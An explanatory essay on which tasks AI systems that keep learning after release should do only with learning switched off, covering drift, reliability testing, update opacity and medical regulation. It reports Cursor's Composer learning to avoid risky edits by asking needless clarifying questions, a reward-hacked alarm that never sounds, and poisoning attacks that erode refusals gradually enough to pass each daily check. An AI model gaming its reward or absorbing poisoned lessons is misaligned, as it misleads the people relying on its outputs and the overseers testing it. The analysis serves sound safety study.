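# Which tasks should be off limits to AI systems that keep learning in deployment

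## What does it mean for a system to keep learning after release?

Continual learning is an AI system's capacity to keep changing its behaviour after release in response to what it encounters in use. A spam filter that adjusts to the messages its owner marks as junk does this in a modest way. Most AI products do little of it. Their makers train and test them before release, and their behaviour then stays the same unless the maker ships a new version. A system that keeps learning can adapt to a patient, a factory line or a programmer's habits, but it can also learn something wrong after its last test. Manufacturers, hospitals and regulators therefore have to decide which tasks such a system should do only with its learning switched off.

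### Training, freezing and release

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains, and training adjusts them gradually until the network turns inputs into useful outputs. A trained model is in effect a very large file of weights, and release means letting people use it through a company's service or as a download.

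The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), in the essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing a model means no longer changing its weights, so customers receive the same model that evaluators tested, and it does not learn while they use it. The essay's example is an invented coding assistant called CodeBot. Its developers train it on code up to some date, freeze it, check whether it will write malware, and release it. After months of use, they gather user feedback, train a second version, and test that version before it replaces the first.

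*In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating compressed models after release, notes that a released file accumulates a benchmark report, a review by testers who try to make it misbehave, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. Each of these applies to one exact set of numbers, so once the numbers change, the documents no longer describe the file in use. The paper treats this loss of certification as the main drawback of learning in deployment, ahead of the computing time it takes.

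A *frozen system* is a system whose behaviour stays fixed between releases. A *learner* is a system whose behaviour changes after release because of its own experience, without a person approving each change.

### Four levels

Experience can change parts of an AI system other than its weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels according to what experience changes.

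| Level | What experience changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change | A model that treats every query as its first |
| In-context | The record of the current session, which the model takes in again before each answer | Until the session ends | A chatbot that heeds a correction from three messages earlier |
| Storage-based | Notes or files outside the model | Across sessions | Chatbot memory; an agent that edits its own files |
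| Parameter-based | The weights, or the way the system's parts connect | Across sessions | Mostly research systems |

One product can combine several levels, and many do. A chatbot with a memory feature learns within the session and also through its notes.

Not everyone would call the middle two levels learning. For the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a model that recalls a user's name is only looking something up, and Transformer compares Claude's memory to the amnesiac hero of the film *Memento*, who relies on notes tattooed on his skin. The Oxford essay draws the line there because a developer can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. A developer can still repair the weights crudely through *rollback*, a return to an earlier tested version, but this also discards the useful lessons. The difference is real, but it concerns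 how hard the repair is, and it matters little to a person affected by a decision whether the change is in the notes or the weights. If an assistant has written itself a note that a certain supplier's invoices need no checking, it will treat tomorrow's invoice differently, and no tester has seen it do so. The wider definition therefore seems better for deciding which tasks a system may have.

In-context learning is the mildest case because it ends with the session. A ten-minute chat hardly needs a rule, but an agent that works for days in a single session might, especially now that several models can process a million or more tokens (word fragments) at once.

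Pacchiardi and colleagues also give a compact description that covers all four levels. Let *z* be the system's internal state, meaning everything it carries forward: earlier messages, stored notes, the weights themselves. When an input *x* arrives, the system draws its output *y* from a probability distribution that depends on both:

*y* ~ *p*( · | *z*, *x* )

The surroundings then return some feedback *r*, and an update rule, here *U*, produces the next state:

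*z*(next) = *U*( *z*, *x*, *y*, *r* )

In a frozen system, the internal state *z* stays at its starting value, so the distribution of outputs depends only on the input. A system that keeps learning changes *z* as it runs, so the same input can get a different answer a month later.

A hypothetical hospital alarm illustrates the formula. The alarm sounds when a patient's heart rate *x* goes above a threshold, the state *z*, which the maker has set at 120 beats per minute. The output *y* is the alarm or silence, and *r* is the nurse's reaction. The update rule raises the threshold by one beat per minute each time a nurse dismisses an alarm as needless. On the first day, a reading of 130 sets off the alarm. After fifteen dismissals, the threshold is 135 and the same reading no longer sets it off, although nobody decided that 130 had become safe. The maker's tests were accurate when they were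 run, but the results no longer apply to the alarm as it now behaves.

If an alarm's state is a single number, anyone can look at it and see what has happened. A language model has billions of weights, few of which correspond to anything a person could name. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose tracking a *behavioural profile* instead, made up of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as how readily it refuses a dangerous request). The profile excludes the system's tools and permissions and particular facts it has stored, such as a customer's billing record, because these affect what it does in specific situations without changing its general character. *Drift* is the growing difference between the system's present behaviour and the behaviour its testers saw. A memorised billing record adds little to drift compared with a gradual weakening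 of the system's refusals.

### Who approves a change, and who receives it

New versions from a developer fall outside this idea of continual learning, and so does one-off fine-tuning, the extra training that a customer runs on purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude both because neither involves "continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience". The alarm's maker could collect a month of dismissals from the wards, work out a better threshold at head office, try it on recorded heart traces, and have an engineer approve it before it goes out. That is a *reviewed update*: a new version that its makers train away from live use, then test and approve before it replaces the old one. The experience is the same as in the bedside case, and the new threshold might even be the same. But someone has looked at it first. (Medical regulators also accept an arrangement in which they approve the kinds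 of change and the checks in advance, known as a change control plan.)

Frequent updates make it harder to distinguish a system that keeps learning from a series of new releases. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The company collects billions of tokens from live interactions, turns users' responses into reward signals, uses these to adjust all the model's weights, and runs suites of tests on the result. If the tests show no significant regression, the company releases the new version. The whole process takes about five hours, so users can use several versions of Composer in a day.

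Composer has features of both kinds of update. As in a reviewed update, its weights change outside the live conversation and every version is tested. But Jackson and colleagues describe test suites that each version must pass, and mention no person who approves it. If passing the suites is enough for release, Composer is a learner that updates every five hours. Automatic tests are also known to miss what their designers didn't think to measure. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The company found this through monitoring and changed the reward.

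Products are also commonly labelled as continual learning when a person remains in charge of the changes. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* (2026), a newsletter survey, counts more than 20 startups with some form of continual learning at the core of their business. It describes the fastest-arriving part of the trend as systems that save useful memories, analyse records of past work, revise their own instructions and test the proposed changes, while a person keeps the approval step. If that person actually approves each change, the system is not a learner. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec, which makes vision software for factories, released a continual learning feature in 2026. A plant that uses the feature is running a learner unless an engineer checks each retraining before it takes effect.

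It also matters who receives a change. Learning can be *shared*, where everyone's experience alters one central model, or *local*, where separate copies each adapt to their own site or user. Composer, as Cursor described it in March 2026, is shared, so one programmer's annoyance slightly changes the weights that every other programmer gets. Memory in a chatbot is usually local. Suppose the alarm's maker keeps a single threshold for all hospitals. A ward that carelessly dismisses alarms then raises the threshold for patients in other cities, but the maker has only one device to re-test. If every ward has its own threshold, the careless ward harms only its own patients, but after a year fifty wards have fifty different alarms, and testing one reveals little about the others.

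According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, ordinary testing relies on two properties of a frozen system. Its distribution of answers to a given input stays the same over time, and it is the same for every user. Shared learning removes the first property, while local learning removes both, which is a large part of why it is infeasible to test a general-purpose assistant after every step of learning.

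### What learns in use at the end of 2026

Every chatbot that can follow a conversation has in-context learning. Storage-based learning is also common. Agents use it when they keep files for their own later use, as do large chatbots with memory features.

Learning in the weights is much rarer, and around the start of 2026 none of the leading general-purpose models did it. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, wrote that a released model does not typically learn from the information and tasks its users bring. In January 2026, both Transformer and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described frontier models as frozen after release, and the Oxford essay judged that continual learning at scale was still some way off. Later work gives no reason to revise this. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine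 Learning, calls language models "mostly static artifacts" in deployment. Models that alter themselves do exist in research. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) described experiments in which a language model edits its own weights and repairs a damaged copy of itself.

There is no public sign that a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google changes its weights from live use between releases, but that doesn't prove that none does. Companies disclose little about how often they update the models behind their services, as the Oxford essay concedes, and users can't easily tell.

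Composer comes closest to an exception. It is a specialised coding model, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026) reported that a later version, Composer 2.5, beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings on an index of coding agents. The five-hour loop comes from Cursor's account of an earlier version, Composer 1.5. Other companies are also shortening their update cycles. MediaPost reported in 2026 that the startup Trajectory retrains its models weekly and wants to get to hourly updates or even an update at every interaction. AIGazine, a less dependable source, described a weekly round of user feedback, learning and validation for xAI's Grok 4.20, which would still be a series of releases, though frequent ones.

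Engram, a startup working on local learning, wants to write the knowledge of a particular job or organisation into a model's weights. In an interview with the founders, Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* quotes the company's website: "Our models are always training." Engram's work with Microsoft 365 was still a pilot in late August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*.

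Systems other than language models have been learning in deployment for longer, though this gets less attention. Transformer gives social media feeds, which adapt to each user's interests in real time, as a partial example. The ride-hailing company Lyft has used a system that keeps learning to match drivers with passengers, and Cursor has long trained Tab, its tool for predicting a programmer's next edit, on the suggestions that users accept or reject. These systems are narrower than a general-purpose assistant, but they show that people already leave some tasks to systems that keep learning, mostly tasks where a single bad decision does little harm.

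### What "off limits" means

A task is *off limits* if a system may do it only with learning switched off. A frozen system that gets a reviewed update every month may do such a task very well. The limit also need not apply to a whole product. A hospital assistant might keep learning how each doctor likes letters laid out while the part that calculates drug doses stays fixed, provided that nothing learned in the first job can carry over into the second.

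How to switch off learning depends on the level at which it happens. For learning in the weights, no update should reach the live model without approval. The system can keep its stored notes, but a person must check any addition or edit before the system makes it. To prevent learning within a session from carrying over, each case should start in a new session, so that the fortieth patient of the day gets the same system as the first. A system with learning switched off can still be badly wrong, and it will then be wrong in the same way until somebody fixes it.

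Three criteria determine whether a task belongs off limits. The first is whether the harm is *reversible*, meaning that once people notice it, they can undo it or fully compensate for it with acceptable effort and expense. The second is how quickly and accurately errors show up. This depends on the *feedback delay* (the time between a wrong decision and reliable evidence that it was wrong) and on whether the signal the system learns from reflects the harm at all. The third is whether there is a *bounding guarantee*, a proof or physical limit that caps a specified harm regardless of what the system has learned, as long as certain stated assumptions hold.

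## Why is a learner harder to predict than a frozen system?

Predictability can mean knowing what a system will do with one particular input, how far it will drift in a month or a year, or what it will never do, whatever it learns. Learning does not harm these three kinds equally.

Single outputs can be hard to predict even in a frozen system, since a slight change in a photograph's lighting can cause an image classifier to give a badly wrong answer. But a tester can at least count how often a frozen system gives each answer, whereas the same count for a learner goes out of date as the system keeps learning.

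Outer limits on a system's behavior can still hold while it learns, and they are enough for a task when everything inside them is acceptable. Suppose the maker of the hospital alarm, whose threshold rises by one with each dismissal, adds a fixed ceiling of 140 that learning cannot change. Nobody can say what the threshold will be in August, but a reading of 141 will set off the alarm. The ceiling is enough if the ward's doctors agree that heart rates up to 140 can safely go unannounced, but it does not protect patients who are in danger at 130.

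Some tasks need each individual output to be predictable. Two people with identical claims for a benefit should get the same decision. If a system grants one claim in March and refuses the other in April, it has treated one of them unfairly, even if either decision was defensible.

### How experience changes behaviour

The order of a learner's experiences can matter as much as their content. Suppose the alarm has no ceiling, and its threshold starts at 120 and rises by one beat each time the nurse dismisses it. Twenty patients have heart rates of 121, 122 and so on up to 140, and the nurse dismisses every alarm that sounds. If the patients arrive from slowest heart rate to fastest, every one of them sets off the alarm, and the threshold ends at 140. If they arrive in the reverse order, only the first ten set it off, and the threshold ends at 130. A later patient with a heart rate of 135 would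 set off the alarm in the second case but not the first, even though the same twenty patients came before.

To forecast the threshold, a tester would therefore need to know the sequence of future patients as well as the update rule. Neural networks have the same problem, and nobody can calculate their final state by hand. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) cites findings that reordering the training data alone can change the finished model substantially, and that adding data sometimes lowers overall accuracy.

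A network also stores its skills in shared weights, so learning one skill can damage another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, in a small network that learned to add one to a number and then lost that skill while learning to add two.

A hypothetical invoice checker with two weights shows how learning from one kind of case can change how a system handles another. The checker adds one point if the supplier is new and one if the sum is suspiciously round, and sends any invoice with two points to a person. It then receives a month of harmless invoices from new suppliers, none for round sums, and learns to lower the new-supplier weight to zero. An invoice with both warning signs now scores one and goes through unchecked, although no such invoice came in that month. Weights of zero and two would have handled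 both kinds of invoice correctly, but the checker had no reason to raise the second weight because none of the month's invoices had a round sum.

The usual remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones. This works for skills that somebody thought to protect, and for which somebody kept the examples. (In a language model, the skill at risk may be refusing dangerous requests.)

Some people will also try to teach a learner the wrong thing on purpose, which is known as poisoning. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users tried to make it post vile things, and within hours it was posting racist messages. Microsoft took it down within a day and apologised, saying that a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness the company had overlooked.

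It is unclear how much learning contributed to Tay's failure, though people usually tell it as a story about learning. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that let users make Tay repeat their words, and a frozen chatbot with that feature would have failed in the same way. Microsoft did not explain in its apology how much Tay had learned from its conversations. The case is better evidence of how the public treats such systems, because strangers began attacking Tay for fun almost at once.

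To poison a reviewed update, an attacker has to get bad data past the people who select it and then past the tests, whereas an ordinary user account may be enough to poison a learner. A patient attacker can also keep each change too small to set off a check. Suppose an automatic test accepts each day's version if it refuses at least 99% as many malicious requests as the previous day's version. An attacker who reduces refusals by 1% a day passes every test, and after 100 days the system refuses only about 37% as many malicious requests as it did at the start. Comparing every version with the original would catch this, but it would also block some useful changes.

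A system that learns from a live reward signal can go wrong without an attacker. Suppose the alarm's maker replaces the simple update rule with a reward that deducts one point for each alarm a nurse dismisses. The alarm can then get a perfect score by never sounding. Composer's needless clarifying questions were a milder case of the same problem. A bad reward can create this flaw in a frozen system too, but training stops before release and testers can examine the result. A learner keeps adjusting to raise its score while people depend on it. Its decisions also affect what it learns from next, since a silent alarm gives the nurses nothing to correct.

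### How much testing a claim needs

If nobody can forecast a learner's behaviour from its mechanism, the alternative is to watch it work and count the failures. Engineers gain confidence in many systems they don't fully understand this way, but the method depends on the system staying the same while they count.

Suppose a hospital will accept a system only if it makes fewer than one serious failure in 10,000 decisions. If each decision has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of seeing *n* decisions in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital wants a run so long that a system with an unacceptable failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of producing it. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

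*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a hospital needs about 30,000 decisions without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 decisions. If one failure occurs, the hospital needs about 47,000 decisions in total.

At 1,000 decisions a day, a frozen system needs 30 days without a failure to support the claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 decisions. A learner that changes every night makes only 1,000 decisions as any one version. A day without failures supports only the claim that this version fails fewer than three times in 1,000, which is thirty times weaker, and the version is replaced that night. However long the learner runs, this method can't support the stronger claim for any version.

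There are two ways around this for some tasks. A system that makes a million decisions a day gets through 30,000 in about 43 minutes, so even hourly changes would leave enough time. A developer can also run every new version on 30,000 recorded cases overnight. But the first approach helps only if failures show up straight away. The second requires that somebody knows the right answers and that the recorded cases resemble future ones, and it can't show how nurses or drivers will react to the new version. The difficulty is therefore worst for tasks with few decisions, high stakes and slow results.

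The problem also gets worse the safer a system has to be. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* used the same formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years for the same fleet.

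Aviation sets an even stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a single failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. These figures assume that the probability of failure stays constant. If it varies, Butler and Finelli note, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time that interests them, which requires even more testing.

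Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. After an attempted repair, they see long operation without a failure caused by the repair as the only way to regain confidence that the program is as good as before. They call the harm that a bad fix can do "unbounded". A learner in effect repairs itself all the time, without an engineer first deciding that something is broken.

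Computers have become much faster since then, so many more simulated tests can now be run. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this helps. But they argue that once enough tests can be run, confidence depends on whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

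If a system has run safely for years and one small thing changes, those years should still count as evidence of its safety. Strigini and colleagues at City, University of London, have worked out how much they should count.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) begins with a vehicle that does not change. Before any driving, an assessor has some confidence that the vehicle has no dangerous design fault. If that confidence is 92%, a period without accidents justifies 95% confidence that a further period five times as long will also be free of accidents. For a fleet of constant size, one year without accidents would justify that confidence in the next five. Prior confidence also shortens the road tests, from 275 million miles to 69 million if the assessor was already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than required.

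The method assumes that the probability of failure doesn't change. Bishop and colleagues expect this to hold for something like a self-driving truck in a mine, whose owners avoid altering it for this reason. For cars that receive frequent upgrades, the assessor can count miles driven by old versions as if the newest version had driven them, provided the maker can show convincingly that no upgrade made the car less safe. Any error will then make the car look less safe than it is.

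How convincing does that showing have to be? Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give a formula. Let *p* be the old version's probability of failure, which the assessor somehow knows exactly, and let *c* be the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. Then

expected failure rate of the new version ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

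With *p* at one in 10,000 and *c* at 99%, the limit is about one in 100. The 1% doubt raises the limit to about a hundred times *p*, because that doubt includes the possibility that the new version fails every time. Strigini (2025) uses similar arithmetic for airliners. If 90% of newly certified models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one in a hundred, a passenger on a brand-new model faces a risk of about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the models that certification got wrong.

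A version that always fails is easy to catch. After 1,000 decisions without a failure, the worst-case expected failure rate falls to about 1.04 in 10,000, according to another formula in the same paper. That is almost where it started, so for a system that changes daily, one day without failures would then be nearly enough to restore the original rate.

This depends, however, on the assessor being 99% confident that a change has not made the system worse. An engineer who knows what a reviewed update changed, and has tested it against the old version, might be able to defend that figure. It is hard to see what would justify it when a system has changed itself overnight and nobody has looked at the change. Even if each nightly change did justify 99% confidence, the doubts would accumulate. If they are independent, the assessor's confidence that the current version is no worse than the original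 drops below 95% after six nights and to 74% after thirty. A thousand decisions are enough to expose a disastrous version, but too few to distinguish a failure rate of one in 10,000 from two in 10,000.

Even if the new version is certain to be better, assessors can still misjudge how reliable it is. Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor who reuses the old version's range of likely failure rates, and then adds the new test results, can be too optimistic. Suppose the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail every time, while the new one is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 1,000 uses. The new system is clearly an improvement. But 100 clean tests would prove the old system perfect, while leaving a 48% chance that the new one has its fault, because 100 tests would usually miss a fault that rare.

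*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much old evidence counts after conditions change. In its worked example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer traffic, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then count for about as much as 120 summer ones. The car itself stays the same, and the paper leaves software changes to future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises other methods that do cover vehicles whose software evolves, but one line of that work again assumes that the change was an improvement.

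An assessor could also extrapolate the trend across versions instead of judging each version alone. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) did this with 51 months of road tests by the self-driving car company Waymo, which kept updating its software while human drivers stood ready to take over. This method needs a steady trend, and Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may just make the failure rate go up and down. Even a steady trend may not be enough for the strictest requirements. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which each fix made a program more reliable. They estimated that the program would have needed 23 fixes to reach the aviation standard, and that finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years of running.

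People can still trust a learner, but that trust has to come mostly from something other than its record in deployment, such as a limit that holds no matter what it learns.

### When users cannot tell what changed

People who work with a system also predict its behavior, usually informally. A radiologist learns over several months that a program is reliable on fractures but too quick to flag shadows, and checks its answers accordingly. When the program changes, those habits may no longer match the mistakes it makes.

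Hatherley calls part of this problem *update opacity*, which occurs when an expert user can't explain why the current version of a system answers an input differently than an earlier version did. In one of Hatherley's scenarios, a doctor enters a patient's details and gets a diagnosis. After an update, a second patient arrives with the same symptoms and history, and the program gives a completely different diagnosis. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better. The doctor was already unsure how to weigh the program's diagnosis against a human's, and now also has to weigh it against the program's earlier one.

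Hatherley also cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2019), in which updates sharply lowered the joint performance of people and the systems advising them, though performance recovered as people adjusted. People have time to adjust when updates come every few months, but they may never catch up with a system that changes every day. Small daily changes might, however, be easier to absorb than a large sudden one, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

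Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, reject the three simplest ways to handle updates. Telling users about every change would overwhelm them with detail, telling them nothing would leave them relying on what they knew of an earlier version, and stopping all updates would leave the system outdated as the world changes. They propose a new assessment whenever a change takes a system outside its approved limits. Changes inside those limits would count as tolerable, and users would hear about one only if it passed a set threshold and could affect how far they should rely on the system. A system can therefore stay within its approved limits and still mislead users who have learned to expect a narrower range of behavior.

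A threshold of this kind requires two versions to compare. Each reviewed update produces a new version to compare with the old one, along with a date and usually notes on what changed. The operator of a learner would have to save dated copies and run the same set of cases through each. Otherwise, an investigator who asks in June why the alarm stayed silent in March can examine only the June version.

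## What is lost when a system is frozen?

Freezing a system keeps its test results valid, but the system can't adapt as the world around it changes. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that for many systems this loss is too great.

Behdin and colleagues write about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. Most such systems stop learning at release. The researchers think this is a mistake if the task was too complex for the system to find the best behaviour in training, and if a trustworthy reward signal is still available afterwards. They call this combination *measurable deployment*. A checkers program that has solved the game doesn't qualify, because it has nothing left to learn. A robot vacuum cleaner in a private home mostly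 doesn't qualify either, because it gets too little feedback to learn from.

The surroundings of a deployed system change for four reasons. The system's own actions change them, as when a recommendation system keeps suggesting one kind of content until its users' tastes shift. Outside forces such as seasons, markets and wear on machinery change them too. The owner's goals or the law can change. And new situations will arise because the world is too complex for any system to store in full. Some of these will be rare disasters that the system wrongly treats as impossible.

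Some reasons for letting a system learn in deployment are stronger than others. Wear in a robot's joints may show up first in the robot's own data, so learning from that data makes sense. When the law changes, somebody already knows about it and has to change the system's reward before a learner can adapt, so a reviewed update would work just as well. Rare disasters are the weakest reason, because a system can't learn from one until it has happened.

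Behdin and colleagues also deny that freezing is safer. Testers can catalogue a frozen system's failures before release, but only under the conditions at that time. As conditions change, the system either gets worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. They cite the large literature on safe reinforcement learning as evidence that adaptation and safety are compatible. But much of that research exists because unrestricted learning is dangerous, and they themselves advise keeping a fallback, presumably a frozen one, in case the learner behaves unexpectedly.

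### How much frozen models lose

Researchers can measure decay by training a model on old records and testing it on later ones. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues did this with four standard kinds of model and 32 datasets from weather, hospitals, airlines and the stock market. They trained each model on a year of data and compared its error at release with its error at later dates. Quality declined in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and dataset, even though they had left out datasets with abrupt changes. Some models got worse slowly, while others worked well for a year and then failed suddenly. In some cases the typical error stayed low while individual errors became more erratic, which a check on averages would miss.

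The 91% figure doesn't measure how large the declines were, and the choice of model mattered a great deal. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after a year while a linear model stayed accurate. Choosing a more stable model can therefore be an alternative to learning in deployment.

Recent hospital studies also differ widely on how much worse a model performs as its training data ages. Many report a score called AUROC, which for a model that predicts deaths is the chance that it gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a 2026 study from Hong Kong, a model trained on patients from 2008 scored 0.85 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for a model trained on 2017 data. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling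 of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports a much larger drop, from 0.92 to 0.59, when a model for drug-resistant infections was tested on patients from 2024, though that test covered only 60 cases. By then, the share of infections resistant to all the drugs had halved.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares a frozen model with regularly retrained ones. The researchers trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 to predict on arrival which patients would need admission, then ran it on records from the next six years. The frozen model's daily forecast was off by an average of 7.4 beds. Retraining reduced the error to 4.0 beds when done every six months and 4.5 when done every three, not a significant difference. The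 frozen model still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.875 against about 0.89 for the retrained ones, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed most of the problem.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate a model that predicts deaths within two weeks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, updating the model when its incoming data shifted worked better than leaving it locked. The best interval between updates was 120 days, and longer training made the model forget what it had learned earlier. Outside medicine, *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) found that the performance of a classifier that predicts engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums declined over 52 weeks, and that retraining every quarter largely restored it.

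A frozen model can therefore become much worse, though the ten-year-old model in Hong Kong did almost as well as a new one. The remedies researchers tested were mostly updates every few months, which would leave time for a person to check each update.

### Two systems that learn in use

For evidence about faster learning, Behdin and colleagues turn to two commercial systems. The first is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified version: 0.75 points for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, minus 0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

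0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Cursor trains Tab, its code suggestion model, with a reward that is highest when Tab shows a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but were interrupted by fewer useless ones.

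This is good evidence for training on live reactions, but weaker evidence for never stopping. The figures compare two models, and they would be the same if Cursor had ended all learning on the day it made the new one the default. The cycle is short partly because the training method needs data from the current version, so its length doesn't show that programmers' habits change every two hours.

Cursor's later work on Composer gives a clearer reason to use live data. Jackson and colleagues explain that the computer running the code is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work. In their tests, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. However, a reviewed update can draw on the same reactions. Cursor's competitor GitHub also made progress with other methods. *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance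 rate from a new custom model for GitHub's Copilot assistant, and for a related feature GitHub used reinforcement learning with a purpose-built grader to judge the suggestions. The two companies' percentages aren't comparable because each measured against its own earlier product.

Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders is a purer case, because it learns while it works. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how it estimates the value *V* of a free driver at a given place and time, meaning what that driver can expect to earn over the next few hours. Every few seconds it gathers the waiting riders and free drivers and picks the set of matches with the greatest total value. Each ride then corrects the estimate for the place where it began. Leaving out a discount for later earnings, the rule is

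*V*(start) ← *V*(start) + *α* [ fare + *V*(destination) − *V*(start) ]

where *α* sets how fast the system learns. Suppose the estimate for Oakland at 7 a.m. is $225, and a driver there takes a $45 ride to a part of San Francisco where the estimate is $200. Together that makes $245, which is $20 more than expected. With *α* at 0.1, the Oakland estimate rises by $2, to $227. In Miami, the estimates rose around New Year's Eve, when riders were many and drivers few, and returned to normal a few days later.

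Lyft tested the system in a switchback experiment, turning it on and off across whole regions for a month. It couldn't test the system on half its riders because both halves would have shared the same drivers. With the system on, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

When the system was off, though, Lyft matched riders without any learned estimates of drivers' future earnings. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of using such estimates and updating them live. According to Azagirre and colleagues, earlier ride-hailing systems learned these estimates from stored data and then left them fixed for perhaps a week. A comparison with that design would have shown how much the live updates added. Some of the benefit might not require live updates, since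 a frozen model can still respond to a shortage of drivers if it receives current supply and demand as inputs.

### The argument against locking medical algorithms

In medicine, the dispute is over whether a regulator that has judged a program safe and effective should allow only that version on the market, or also one that keeps learning. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) calls this the "update problem". The question rarely arises for drugs, which stay the same, but much of the promise of medical AI lies in its ability to change.

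Babic and colleagues argue that the distinction between locked and adaptive programs misses the main risks. The link between symptoms and disease can change (concept drift), the mix of patients can change (covariate shift), and a program can treat similar patients very differently (instability). All three can harm patients even when the program is locked. Babic and colleagues therefore want regulators to concentrate on continuous monitoring and put less emphasis on plans that specify changes in advance.

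Gerke, Babic and colleagues describe how locking can discourage improvement in a 2020 follow-up, *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*. If every change may need a new review, a maker has to pay for the review and wait for the result. Proposing an update also suggests that the current product is deficient, which is awkward for the maker if the regulator rejects the update. Makers may therefore prefer to leave an outdated program alone. *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, published in 2025, similarly criticizes regulators in China and Japan, which tend to approve locked versions.

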